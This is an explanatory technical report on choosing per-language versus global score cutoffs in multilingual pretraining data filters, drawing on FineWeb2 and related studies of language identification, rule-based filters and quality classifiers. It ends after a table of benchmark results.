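# Per-language and global cutoffs in multilingual pretraining data filters

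## How a filter cutoff decides what stays in a multilingual corpus

A filter cutoff is the score that separates the documents an automatic filter keeps from those it removes. Developers of large language models set many cutoffs when they turn raw web pages into training text. In a multilingual corpus, each cutoff also affects how much text remains in each language. Developers can use one cutoff for all languages or set a separate one for each, and the two choices can produce very different corpora.

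Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that often totals trillions of tokens. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, but its command of a language comes largely from the pretraining text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, growing by three to five billion a month. A good part of it is boilerplate, error messages and repetition, and programs do the sorting because there is too much for people to read.

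### From web crawl to corpus

The sorting runs as a pipeline, usually starting with crude steps that take little compute. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline that turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. They dropped pages whose addresses matched a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the readable text from the page code. They also set aside the documents that had cleared a cutoff for English, about 40% of the total, and began FineWeb2 with the other 60%. A language identifier then labelled each remaining document. Next they reduced clusters of near-identical documents to one copy each, then applied rules about surface features such as repeated words. Other teams add a trained model that scores documents for quality, and some add another that scores them for toxicity.

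Deduplication compares documents with one another, while most other steps score each document and compare the score with a cutoff. The relevant scores are a language identifier's confidence, simple statistics of the text, and a trained classifier's output.

A language identifier guesses a text's language and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Corpus builders have chosen different cutoffs even for English. Albalak and colleagues list 0.99 for C4, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.5 for Dolma, and suspect that the later builders went lower partly because bigger models need more text. Language identification can remove far more text than the other filters. In *FLUX* (2026), which describes an English corpus drawn from a 2025 crawl, it removed 81% of the tokens, while the rule on average word length removed 0.12%.

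That word-length rule uses a rule-based statistic, meaning a count or ratio that a program can compute without a model. Common rules for English discard documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or documents in which one repeated line makes up over 30% of the text. Cutoffs tuned on English work poorly for other languages because Chinese words have fewer characters on average and German words have more.

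A quality classifier is a model that scores documents for traits such as educational value or resemblance to trusted text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which is widely used for English, rates educational value from 0 to 5. For a European model, *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) used English documents that scored above 2 and raised the cutoff to 3 for the later phases of training. Toxicity classifiers also score documents, but harm filters remove the high-scoring documents instead of keeping them. A language therefore loses too much text if a quality classifier scores its documents unduly low or a toxicity classifier scores them unduly high.

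### Global, fixed-share and calibrated cutoffs

Write s(x) for the score of document x, and l for its language. A global cutoff is a single number t. A quality filter with a global cutoff keeps x, whatever its language, if

s(x) ≥ t

A per-language cutoff puts a separate number t_l in place of t, and the filter keeps x if

s(x) ≥ t_l

A harm filter reverses the inequality and keeps document x if s(x) < t with a global cutoff, or if s(x) < t_l with per-language cutoffs. The retention rate r_l is the share of documents in language l that the filter keeps.

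The notation allows any method of choosing t_l. Sometimes builders set it by hand. For a tool that scores pairs of translated sentences, *EuroLLM-9B* used a cutoff of 0.6 for Portuguese and 0.5 for every other language. Two other rules are more systematic and need names.

A fixed-share cutoff keeps the same percentage of documents in each language. The builder ranks each language's documents by score and sets that language's cutoff, t_l, so that the chosen percentage scores above it. For example, the toxicity filter in *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, removes the 5% of documents in each language with the highest predicted toxicity. Penedo and colleagues tried a related rule for surface statistics, setting each language's cutoff to remove the same fraction that the English cutoff removes in English.

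A calibrated cutoff equalises an error rate. For a harm filter the obvious error is the false positive, a harmless document that the filter removes. The builder picks t_l so that

P( s(x) ≥ t_l | x is harmless and in language l ) = α

with the same α for every language. For a quality filter the matching error would be a good document that the filter throws away. Either version requires documents in each language that somebody has already judged good or bad. Such labels are scarce for low-resource languages, meaning those with little text on the web, as Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, point out. A fixed-share cutoff needs only the scores, which probably explains much of its popularity.

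Keeping "the top 10%" is a fixed-share cutoff only if the builder takes 10% of each language separately. If the builder ranks the text from all languages together and keeps the top 10%, the cutoff is global, because the same minimum score applies to every language.

Some filters have no fixed cutoff. Albalak and colleagues describe one that Brown and colleagues used on the web data for GPT-3, which compared each document's score with a randomly drawn number. Some low-scoring pages got through, but a language with lower scores still loses more of its text under this kind of filter.

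### What a small difference in scores does

Suppose a quality classifier scores a crawl that contains a million documents in each of English, language B and language C. Scores in each language are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 0 for English, −0.5 for B and −1 for C. The builder wants to keep the top-scoring 10% of English documents, so they set the cutoff at 1.28 and apply it to all three languages.

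For language B, the cutoff is now 1.78 standard deviations above the average, and only about 3.7% of a normal curve lies beyond it. For language C, it is 2.28 standard deviations above, which leaves about 1.1%.

| Language | Average score | Kept under a global cutoff of 1.28 | Share of the filtered corpus | Cutoff that would keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 10% | 67% | 1.28 |
| B | −0.5 | 3.7% | 25% | 0.78 |
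| C | −1 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.28 |

The three languages went in with a third of the documents each. They come out at roughly 67%, 25% and 8%. In general, if language l supplies a share w_l of the documents before filtering, its share afterwards is

w_l r_l / Σ_k w_k r_k

where the sum runs over all the languages k. Only the ratios between retention rates matter. A fixed-share cutoff makes all the rates equal, so they cancel, and the language mix of the crawl passes through unchanged (counted in documents; the mix in tokens can still move if the filter favours long documents more in one language than in another). Under a global cutoff, a language that starts small can nearly vanish. If language C supplied 10% of a crawl and English the other 90%, C would end with 1.2%.

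A stricter cutoff widens the gap between languages. With a cutoff at the English median, English keeps 50% and language C keeps 16%, a ratio of about three to one. The ratio rises to nearly nine to one when the cutoff keeps the top tenth of English, and to about 23 to one when it keeps the top hundredth. This happens because a normal curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. Real scores need not follow a normal curve. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports scores bunched near zero with a flatter tail above. With a heavier tail the ratios would climb more slowly, so the exact percentages should not be applied to any actual corpus. But quality filters normally select from the far end of a distribution, where small differences in the average greatly change how much of each language is kept.

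Harm filters usually remove only a small share of the text, so the same arithmetic changes the language mix less. If a global cutoff removes the top 5% of English by toxicity score, a language whose scores sit half a standard deviation higher loses 12.6%, and one a full standard deviation higher loses 26%. If the three languages started with equal shares, they end at 37%, 34% and 29%. The shares change little even though the third language has lost about a quarter of its text, specifically the text the classifier scored as toxic.

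### A shared classifier does not imply a shared cutoff

A multilingual filter can use one classifier for all languages or a separate one for each. Whether to apply one cutoff to all languages or a separate one to each is a different decision, though the two are easy to confuse. Descriptions such as "a multilingual filter" don't indicate which kind of cutoff was used.

The same classifier has been used with both kinds of cutoff. Sabolčec and colleagues built it to cover more than 100 languages by translating web documents into English, scoring the translations with an existing English classifier, and training a small network to predict those scores from the original text. In their own experiments, they used a fixed-share cutoff, keeping the top 10% of documents in each language. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) applied a global cutoff to the multilingual scores, keeping every document that scored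 at least 3 across French, German, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, which left 1.56% of 2.37 billion documents. That figure is an average over the six languages, and the share kept in any one language can be far from it.

Filters with a separate classifier for each language normally have separate cutoffs too. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained one classifier for each of 20 languages and set each cutoff according to the percentage of documents they wanted to keep. That percentage also varied by language; it was 10% for languages with plenty of text and 56% for Arabic. The toxicity filter in *Apertus* also has a classifier for each language, but it removes the same percentage, 5%, in every language.

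Using a separate classifier for each language with one global cutoff is hard to defend. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) trained three small classifiers to rate educational value, each on ratings from a different language model. The three ranked documents in much the same order, with rank correlations above 0.87, but their scores were on different scales. The classifier trained on Gemma's ratings consistently gave the highest scores, followed by the one trained on Mistral's and then the one trained on Llama's, so a score of 3 meant something different for each. Ali and colleagues concluded that an absolute cutoff such as 3 has no general validity without extensive testing, and they switched to percentiles. Since the scales differed even between classifiers built for the same task and languages, classifiers trained on different languages are unlikely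 to share a scale by chance.

The choice of classifier and the choice of cutoff also have separate effects on the finished model. Turki and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on filtered French text and averaged their accuracy over eight benchmarks. The average was 40.9% with a French-only classifier that kept 10% of documents. A multilingual classifier gave 40.6% when it kept 10% and 42.1% when it kept 15%. A new random seed for the classifier's training sample could shift the French result by 0.8 points, so the 0.3-point difference between classifiers is within the noise. The 1.5-point gain from keeping more documents exceeds that shift, but not by a wide margin.

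### The score, the share or the error rate

A corpus builder who sets cutoffs for many languages must choose what to make equal across them. A global cutoff applies the same score threshold to every language, a fixed-share cutoff keeps the same share of text in each, and a calibrated cutoff gives each the same error rate. In general, no set of cutoffs can do all three.

In another invented example, a fixed-share harm filter removes 5% of the documents in every language, while 2% of the documents in language D and 10% of those in language E are toxic. Even if the classifier ranks documents perfectly, the filter must remove at least three harmless documents out of every hundred in D and leave at least half of the toxic documents in E. A fixed-share cutoff ignores, by design, each language's base rate, which is the true percentage of its documents that are toxic.

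A global cutoff allows for different base rates across languages, but it depends on the scores being comparable. If harmless documents have the same distribution of scores in every language, a single threshold t gives the same false positive rate everywhere, however much toxic text each language contains, so the global cutoff is already calibrated. If the classifier instead scores everything in one language higher by a constant amount, and the languages are otherwise alike, the fixed-share cutoff is calibrated and the global cutoff removes too much of that language's text. In the earlier example, language C's scores would look the same whether its documents were really less educational on average or the classifier scored the same content lower in C than in English, which is known as a score shift.

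Builders can test cutoffs for quality filters by training models on the filtered data and comparing them, and nearly all published training experiments on cutoffs do this. There is much less evidence for filters that judge harm or values. The error to be equalised across languages is also in dispute for these filters, because no one can count false positives until people agree on what counts as harmless.

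## Setting cutoffs for language identification and rule-based filters

Before FineWeb2, most multilingual corpora applied a single language-confidence cutoff to every language. For mC4, a Google corpus in 101 languages described in *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) ran each page through cld3, a small language identifier, and removed pages with confidence below 70%. The pipeline for Facebook's CC-100, described in *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), used another identifier, fastText, and discarded any page whose best score was 0.5 or lower.

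Both teams already had doubts about applying one rule across languages. C4, the English corpus that mC4 extended, dropped lines that didn't end in an English punctuation mark. Many languages use other marks, so Xue and colleagues instead required at least three lines of 200 or more characters in every language. Wenzek and colleagues set cutoffs separately for each language on a second score, perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page. Perplexities were tightly bunched in some languages and widely spread in others. The team attributed this to the size of each Wikipedia (the English model had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one) and doubted that some languages had worse pages. They therefore split each language's pages into equal thirds by perplexity, which amounts to a fixed-share cutoff.

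*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine translation project at Meta, varied the confidence cutoff by language, using 0.5 by default and 0.9 for languages that would still have enough text after stricter filtering. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, uses no confidence cutoff and labels every document with its most likely language.

### A confidence cutoff computed from each language's scores

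For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID, a language identifier with about 1,880 labels. The confidence score it gives a page depends partly on the language. If a language has a close relative, GlotLID divides its confidence between the two, so a clean page can get a low score. For a language like Russian, with plenty of training text, nearly every page scores close to 1.

Their rule sets the cutoff for language l from the scores of all the documents that carry its label:

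t_l = max{ 0.3, min{ 0.9, median − σ } }

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The rule sets the cutoff one standard deviation below the median, but never above 0.9 or below 0.3.

In an invented example with two languages, language F has no close relatives, and its scores have a median of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.14. The FineWeb2 rule subtracts the standard deviation from the median, which gives a cutoff of 0.82, within the rule's bounds. Language G closely resembles a larger neighbour, and its scores have a median of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting gives 0.10, which the lower bound raises to 0.3. mC4's cutoff of 0.7 would keep some F pages that the FineWeb2 rule removes, but it would remove well over half of G's pages. Without the lower bound, the FineWeb2 rule would keep pages that the identifier had assigned to G with only 10% confidence.

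Penedo and colleagues arrived at the rule by training models. They picked nine test languages and, in each, raised the cutoff in steps that mostly removed another 5% of the documents. At each step they trained a 1.46-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of what was left. They then averaged its benchmark scores, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect result 100. (A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly gets 20.)

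| Language | Best-scoring cutoff | Documents removed there | Cutoff from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.900 | 5.4% | 0.88 |
| Russian | 0.918 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Thai | 0.961 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.866 | 10% | 0.88 |
| French | 0.932 | 20% | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.895 and 0.937 | 25% and 30% | 0.74 |
| Telugu | 0.701 | 25% | 0.70 |
| Hindi | 0.483 and 0.557 | 5% and 10% | 0.68 |
| Swahili | 0.544 | 70% | 0.30 |

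Arabic and Russian did best with cutoffs above 0.8 because most of their pages score near 1, so a high cutoff removes few of them. The few pages below 0.9 are probably garbled, mixed or in another language. The Arabic average rose from 14.9 with no cutoff to 16.1 at 0.9, then fell to 15.2 at 0.968, where the filter removed 10% of the documents.

Most pages labelled Swahili had low language-identification scores, and a few had high ones. A cutoff of 0.3 removed 64% of the pages and raised the average from 8.8 to 10.9. Penedo and colleagues describe a cutoff around 0.3 as the best for Swahili, but their highest average, 11.6, came at 0.544. The results show that a low cutoff is a good deal better than none for Swahili, but 0.544 was the strictest cutoff they tried, so the results don't show whether a higher one, such as 0.7, would have been worse.

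The case against a global cutoff is stronger on quantity. With GlotLID's scores, a cutoff of about 0.7 would remove 3% of Arabic, a quarter of Telugu and more than 70% of Swahili. (The losses in mC4 itself would differ, since cld3 produces different scores.)

The formula's value fell within or very close to the best-scoring range for seven of the nine languages, but not for Chinese or Hindi. The team wrote the formula after looking at these same results, which weakens the support they give it. The scores are also noisy. In Turkish the average was 10.9 without a cutoff, 9.3 at 0.724 and 11.5 at 0.866, and the dip is probably due to chance. In Hindi the best cutoff scored only 0.1 higher than no cutoff.

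A high confidence score does not guarantee clean text either. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, reports that fastText often gave scores close to 100% to pages on which at most 40% of the characters were Thai. The later filters have to remove such pages.

### Five ways to adapt a rule written for English

After language identification and deduplication, FineWeb2 applied three groups of rules about surface features, all taken from FineWeb, its English predecessor. The FineWeb quality rules measure how many lines lack closing punctuation and the ratio of lines to words. The Gopher quality rules, named after a DeepMind language model, cover average word length and the share of words without letters. The Gopher repetition rules limit repeated lines and phrases.

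FineWeb 2 kept several cutoffs global. Every language kept the 50-word minimum and the limit of one symbol for every ten words, and only the program that splits text into words changed. FineWeb 2 also raised the permitted share of characters in duplicate lines from 1% to 10% for all languages. It dropped C4's rules because, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* code repository, they seemed to make the multilingual models worse. The repository's configuration files list the cutoffs for each language.

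For the remaining rules, Penedo and colleagues compared five ways to adapt an English cutoff to another language. For example, English filters commonly cap average word length at 10 characters, as *FLUX* does. Suppose that average word length in English documents has a mean of 5, a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that this cap removes 1% of the documents. Suppose also that in an invented language H, which forms long compound words, the mean is 8, the median 7.5 and the standard deviation 2.4.

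| Method | Rule | Calculation for H | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Copy the English cutoff | None | 10 |
| MeanStd | Stay the same number of standard deviations from the mean | 10 is 2.5 above the English mean; 8 + 2.5 × 2.4 | 14 |
| Quantile | Remove the same share as the English cutoff removes in English | The longest 1% of H's documents start at 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 10Tail | Remove 10% | The longest 10% start at 11 | 11 |
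| MedianRatio | Multiply the English cutoff by the ratio of the medians | 10 × 7.5 / 5 | 15 |

Copying the English limit would remove about 18% of H, mostly ordinary prose. The other four methods allow for H's longer words but make different assumptions. MedianRatio uses only the median, so it fails if the median is zero, which could easily happen with repetition rules because many documents repeat nothing. MeanStd also accounts for the spread. Quantile assumes that H has the same share of bad documents as English, and 10Tail assumes that every language has 10%, whatever the rule measures.

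In this report's terms, Quantile and 10Tail are fixed-share cutoffs, but the share is fixed in a reference text, which can be either the crawl or Wikipedia. If 10% of H's Wikipedia articles exceed a limit of 11, perhaps 25% of its web pages do, and the filter removes them. In another language, a limit set the same way might remove 15%. A fixed-share cutoff set on Wikipedia therefore lets retention rates differ between languages, depending on how much each language's web pages differ from its Wikipedia articles.

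### Ranking the methods with 207 models

Penedo and colleagues tested the methods on each group of rules separately, computing the cutoffs once from Common Crawl and once from Wikipedia. They skipped any combination in which a single rule would have removed more than 75% of some language's data or the filter would have removed nothing. This left 23 set-ups, counting an unfiltered baseline for each group. They trained one model per set-up in each of the nine languages, 207 in all, each on 29 billion tokens. Within each group, they ranked each language's models by average benchmark score, then averaged each set-up's ranks across languages. A lower average rank is better, and a dash marks a skipped set-up.

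| Method and reference text | FineWeb quality | Gopher quality | Gopher repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7.00 | 6.33 | 6.22 |
| English | – | – | 4.22 |
| 10Tail, Common Crawl | – | 5.22 | 3.33 |
| MeanStd, Common Crawl | 5.22 | – | **2.22** |
| MedianRatio, Common Crawl | 4.00 | 3.89 | – |
| Quantile, Common Crawl | 4.33 | 4.56 | 4.11 |
| 10Tail, Wikipedia | **3.00** | 4.44 | – |
| MeanStd, Wikipedia | 5.00 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
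| MedianRatio, Wikipedia | 3.89 | 4.22 | – |
| Quantile, Wikipedia | 3.56 | **3.22** | 4.00 |

FineWeb2 uses the best-performing method for each group of rules: 10Tail on Wikipedia for the FineWeb quality rules, Quantile on Wikipedia for the Gopher quality rules, and MeanStd on Common Crawl for the repetition rules.

If the eight set-ups in the first column were equally good, each one's average rank over nine languages would be near 4.5, give or take about 0.8. The unfiltered baseline, at 7.00, is far outside that range and also came last in the other two columns, so filtering clearly helped. The evidence for choosing among the adapted methods is weaker. For the Gopher quality rules, Quantile on Wikipedia beat MedianRatio on Common Crawl by 0.67, which could easily be luck. MeanStd's lead on the repetition rules is the most convincing of the three wins. Ranks also don't show the size of the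 differences, so a method could win a column by very small margins in most languages.

Only the last column compares adapted cutoffs directly with English ones. For the two groups of quality rules, the English cutoffs failed the screening, so no model was trained with them. A rule that removes more than three quarters of a language is unusable there, though it might work in the other eight. For the repetition rules, the English cutoffs ranked 4.22, worse than every adapted method but close to three of them. MeanStd ranked 2.22 and removed about as much text, an average of 25.6% of the data against 26.4% for the English cutoffs. Its advantage therefore came from removing different documents or from spreading the losses differently across languages. This is the study's best evidence for adapting a cutoff that already works tolerably well.

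The whole filtering step also helped in longer runs. For six of the nine languages, Penedo and colleagues report scores for models trained on 350 billion tokens of data from before and after the step. The average score rose in all six, by between 0.9 points in Thai and 3.9 in French.

The cutoffs also affect which documents a model sees more than once. In its last step, FineWeb2 repeats some of the pages that originally had duplicates. It groups documents by how many copies the crawl contained and measures what share of each group the filters removed. It repeats documents from the group with the lowest removal rate ten times, and keeps only one copy of documents from groups with above-average removal rates. A cutoff that suits a language badly can therefore also distort the weights of the surviving text.

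### Small languages with a large relative

An adapted confidence cutoff still can't rescue a language whose label attracts mostly foreign text. The trouble is numbers. Let x be the share of web pages that are really in the language, r the share of those that the identifier recognises, and f the share of all other pages that it mislabels as this language. The share of correct documents among those with the label, called precision, is

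precision = x r / ( x r + (1 − x) f )

Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is in the target language, and that the identifier recognises 95% of these pages and mislabels 0.1% of the rest. Out of ten million pages, it keeps 950 that are in the language and about 10,000 that are not. Precision is under 9%, although the same identifier would score very well on a test set with equal amounts of each language. The mislabelling rate is much higher when the crawl includes a large, closely related language, because the identifier relies on short strings of letters that both languages share.

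Penedo and colleagues therefore added a filter based on distinctive words. For each language, they listed words with at least 85% of their occurrences in that language. A word that occurs 90 times in Bavarian text and 10 times everywhere else would qualify. Most of the 1,900 languages with a list had very few documents without a listed word. In about a third of the languages, such documents made up more than 10% of the total, and the filter removed them. Some lists were too short to judge documents fairly, as with Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its vocabulary with English. The filter therefore kept documents whose web address contained a term associated with the language, such as "naija" or ".ng".

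Native speakers checked 2,000 random documents in each of three languages. With the filter, precision rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian and from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, which is spoken in northern Iran and uses the same script as Persian. For Moroccan Arabic it rose only from 1.8% to 4.1%, so almost all the remaining documents were still in the wrong language. The identifier's training data represented Moroccan Arabic poorly, and a document needed only one matching word to pass the filter. The filter removed few genuine documents, keeping 98% of those in Bavarian, 95% in Gilaki and 89% in Moroccan Arabic.

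Later corpora have the same problem. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) asked fluent speakers to inspect samples from a European research consortium's collection in nearly 200 languages. They estimated that 66–75% of the Bosnian documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. For Asturian, which the identifier confuses with Spanish, the estimate was 19–31%. Retention rates for such languages are hard to interpret because much of the text a filter keeps or removes is in another language.

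### FineWeb2 against other corpora

To test the finished pipeline, Penedo and colleagues trained models on FineWeb2 and on earlier multilingual corpora, including mC4 and CC-100. They used the nine languages from the design experiments and five new ones: German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. FineWeb2 produced the best model of any multilingual corpus in 11 of the 14 languages.

The five new languages are the fairer test, because nobody had tuned the pipeline on them. FineWeb2 scored highest in three of them. Its widest lead was in Japanese, where it averaged 21.8 against 18.0 for the runner-up, CulturaX. HPLT 2.0 scored slightly higher than FineWeb2 in German (17.1 to 17.0) and clearly higher in Indonesian (22.4 to 20.3).

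Some corpora built for a single language also outperformed FineWeb2. The comparison included ArabicWeb24 for Arabic, Croissant for French, and Sangraha for Hindi and Telugu. Native speakers often helped design such corpora. Penedo and colleagues accept that experts working by hand on one language can still do better than automatic adaptation. This approach would be hard to extend to a thousand languages, many of which have no such experts available.

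FineWeb2 did less well in a later comparison by Oepen and colleagues. They trained 2.15-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in seven European languages, of which only French was among FineWeb2's 14. MADLAD-400, an older and smaller corpus from Google, did best overall. HPLT 3.0 came second, and FineWeb2 roughly tied with HPLT 2.0 for third. Oepen and colleagues had no explanation for MADLAD-400's success and called for follow-up studies.

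Comparisons between whole corpora are weak evidence about cutoffs, because the corpora also differ in their crawls, text extraction and handling of duplicates, and FineWeb2 repeats selected pages. The 207-model test is better evidence on the rule-based cutoffs, because only the filtering changed, and it supports adapting them to each language. But the design experiments covered only two low-resource languages, Swahili and Telugu, while the finished corpus covers 1,868 language-script combinations. The models were also small, and the runs mostly short. The benchmarks tested reading, general knowledge and common sense but, as the team notes, not bias or diversity. Better scores on them are evidence about quality filters, and apply to filters for harm or values only by analogy.

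Each model in these experiments was also trained on a single language. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of a filter, but it left unmeasured how a multilingual model is affected when a global cutoff shrinks one language's share of a mixed corpus. We can predict the shares themselves from retention rates.

### Wikipedia as the standard of normal text

Two of FineWeb2's three winning methods use Wikipedia as their reference for normal text, so errors in a small Wikipedia become errors in the filter. This happened with Dagbani, a Niger–Congo language with about a million native speakers. After language identification, Penedo and colleagues had two terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, nearly all of it English and German. One of their rules requires at least two stopwords, the very common words of a language, and should have removed this text. It removed very little because many pages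 on the Dagbani Wikipedia had been copied untranslated from the English Wikipedia, so the list of Dagbani stopwords was full of English. After the team cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

Even a clean Wikipedia represents only one kind of writing, so a 10Tail cutoff treats whatever is rare in encyclopedia articles as abnormal. The rule on closing punctuation could easily exclude song lyrics, recipes or chat, whose lines often end without any. Wenzek and colleagues saw something similar with perplexity. Valid pages, including conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, ended up in the worst third because their vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues decided not to delete anything based on that score.

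A quality filter can remove a larger share of documents from its own reference source than from another source. Because no one had labelled any Somali text for quality, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scored each document by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in 2,221 longer Somali Wikipedia articles. It then removed the lowest-scoring 15% of all documents, which included 21% of the Wikipedia documents in the corpus but only 6% of those from CC-100. The removed Wikipedia pages may mostly have been stubs, since the reference set excluded articles of under 200 words.

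For languages without a Wikipedia, FineWeb2 derives its cutoffs from GlotLID's training corpus, where the only clean text is often the Bible. In 70% of FineWeb2's language–script pairs, most of the documents that survive filtering come from Bible and Wikipedia sites. The web may offer little else in those languages, but cutoffs derived from Bible text are unlikely to make the surviving documents more varied.

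*DCAD-2000* (2025), a corpus in more than 2,000 languages, avoids preset cutoffs by treating cleaning as anomaly detection, looking for documents with unusual features. This method still needs some body of text to define what is usual. Penedo and colleagues published FineWeb2's text from before filtering, so others could recompute the cutoffs from news or forum posts and train models on the result.

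## Setting cutoffs on the scores of quality classifiers

Corpus builders use quality classifiers to remove low-quality pages, such as casino advertisements, that pass rules about punctuation, repetition and word length. In multilingual corpora, they usually keep a fixed share of pages by classifier score, most often the top 10% in each language. Several training experiments show that this works better than using no classifier. There is less evidence that 10% is the right share, and hardly any on how a global cutoff would compare.

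### What a quality score measures

Most recent multilingual classifiers have two parts. An embedding model turns a document into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they are in different languages. A small neural network then turns those numbers into a score. Changing the cutoff takes almost no computing time once every document has a score, but testing the change takes a lot. Messmer and colleagues needed about 1,100 GPU-hours to train one model with a billion parameters on 119 billion tokens, which helps explain why teams have tried so few cutoffs.

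The meaning of a score depends on the examples that the network learned from. For each language's network, Messmer and colleagues used up to 80,000 trusted texts, mostly exam questions and instructions with answers, and an equal number of random documents from FineWeb2. With equal numbers of both, a perfect network would give document x the score

s(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) )

where p(x) is the frequency of documents like x among the trusted texts, and q(x) is their frequency in that language's crawl. The score therefore depends on the rest of the crawl as well as on the document.

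Suppose that encyclopedia-style articles make up 20% of the trusted texts in each of two invented languages, J and K, but 1% of the crawl in J and 5% in K. Such an article scores 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 0.95, in J and 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 0.80, in K. A global cutoff of 0.9 would keep these articles in J and discard them in K, where they are five times as common. Real networks only approximate the formula, but it is a good reason not to compare scores across classifiers of this type.

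The JQL classifiers from Ali and colleagues rate educational value from 0 to 5, as does one of the two classifiers that Sabolčec and colleagues adapted from English. A global cutoff makes more sense with ratings, since a 3 is supposed to mean the same thing in every language. But a 3 from the adapted classifier may not mean what it did in the English original. Sabolčec and colleagues trained their network to minimise absolute error, which favours predictions near the median rating of similar documents. The network therefore probably gives fewer extreme scores than the original, which would make a cutoff of 3 stricter.

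A classifier's rankings transfer to a new language better than its scores do. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top 10% of French documents began at 0.027, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have kept very little. Yet a model trained on that top 10% averaged 41.5% on eight French benchmarks, against 40.9% with a classifier trained on French and 39.5% with no classifier. The 0.6-point lead over the French classifier is within the noise, so the two classifiers probably ranked French documents about equally well.

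Ali and colleagues found the same thing with language models as raters. Gemma's ratings tended to be about a point higher than people's, but Gemma was among the best models at ranking documents correctly. They argue against a universal cutoff of 3 because scorers differ in this way. Evidence against a global cutoff would have to show that one scorer gives equally good documents different scores in two languages, and their argument doesn't show that.

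### Fixed shares in practice

Messmer and colleagues released FineWeb2-HQ, a corpus containing the top 10% of FineWeb2 in each of 20 languages. That leaves 55 million documents in Russian and 4 million in Vietnamese. They stopped at 20 languages because the number of documents per language drops quickly after that, and a strict filter would leave too little text.

They kept larger shares for smaller languages, 56% for Arabic and 65% for Danish, only in their experiments. They chose these shares to leave about 70 billion tokens in each language, enough to train a model with little repetition, so the shares are not estimates of how much good text each language has.

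In those experiments, each model was trained on one language. In Chinese, German and French, models trained on the top 10% needed about 20 billion tokens to match a model trained on 119 billion unfiltered ones. The gains in Arabic and Danish were smaller. In Arabic, the best classifier had an average rank of 2.8 among seven set-ups, against 4.0 for unfiltered data. In Chinese, the ranks were 1.7 and 5.2. But the filter removed much less text in Arabic and Danish, so we can't tell whether these languages benefit less from filtering or were filtered less.

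Ali and colleagues set their cutoffs at quantiles. A cutoff at the 0.6 quantile keeps the top 40% of documents, and one at 0.7 keeps the top 30%. They kept a document only if it reached the cutoff on all three of their scorers:

s_k(x) ≥ q_k for k = 1, 2 and 3

where q_k is the chosen quantile of scorer k. Because all three had to agree, the filter kept less than the nominal share. At the 0.6 quantile it would keep 40% if the scorers ranked documents identically and 6.4% if their rankings were unrelated. The three rankings were close, so the true figure should be nearer to 40%.

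Ali and colleagues applied this filter to FineWeb2's text before rule-based filtering and compared the result with that of FineWeb2's own rules in 13 European languages. At the 0.6 quantile, their filter kept 4.8% more tokens than the rules, and the models trained on them scored 4.6% higher on benchmarks. At 0.7, it kept 15.8% fewer tokens and the models scored 7.2% higher. The benchmark gains are relative changes in the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, a smoother measure than accuracy. The rules had been removing some useful text and keeping some that was not worth including.

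The team calculated the quantiles separately for each scorer, but they don't specify whether they also did so for each language. If they ranked all languages together, their rule was a global cutoff. Compared with FineWeb2's rules, the 0.6 quantile kept over 9% more tokens in Spanish and 16% more in Polish, while the 0.7 quantile kept 2% more in Arabic and 40% fewer in Thai. Differences like these could arise with either per-language or global cutoffs, because FineWeb2's rules remove different amounts in each language.

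It is also unclear how much the agreement requirement helped. In Spanish, the three scorers together selected better training data than Gemma's or Llama's scorer alone at the same 0.7 quantile. But requiring agreement makes the filter stricter, and stricter filters did better in this study anyway. A fair comparison would have lowered the quantile for the three scorers until together they kept as much text as a single scorer.

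Sabolčec and colleagues tested the top 10% at larger scales. They trained a 1B-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages. They also continued training an existing 3B model on 50 billion tokens and an existing 8B model on 63 billion. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, in per cent.

| Filter | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.52 | 44.00 | 52.85 |
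| Messmer and colleagues' classifiers | 40.94 | 44.96 | 53.02 |
| Turki and colleagues' multilingual classifier | 41.21 | 45.06 | 53.36 |
| Adapted from FineWeb-Edu | **41.41** | 45.01 | 53.19 |
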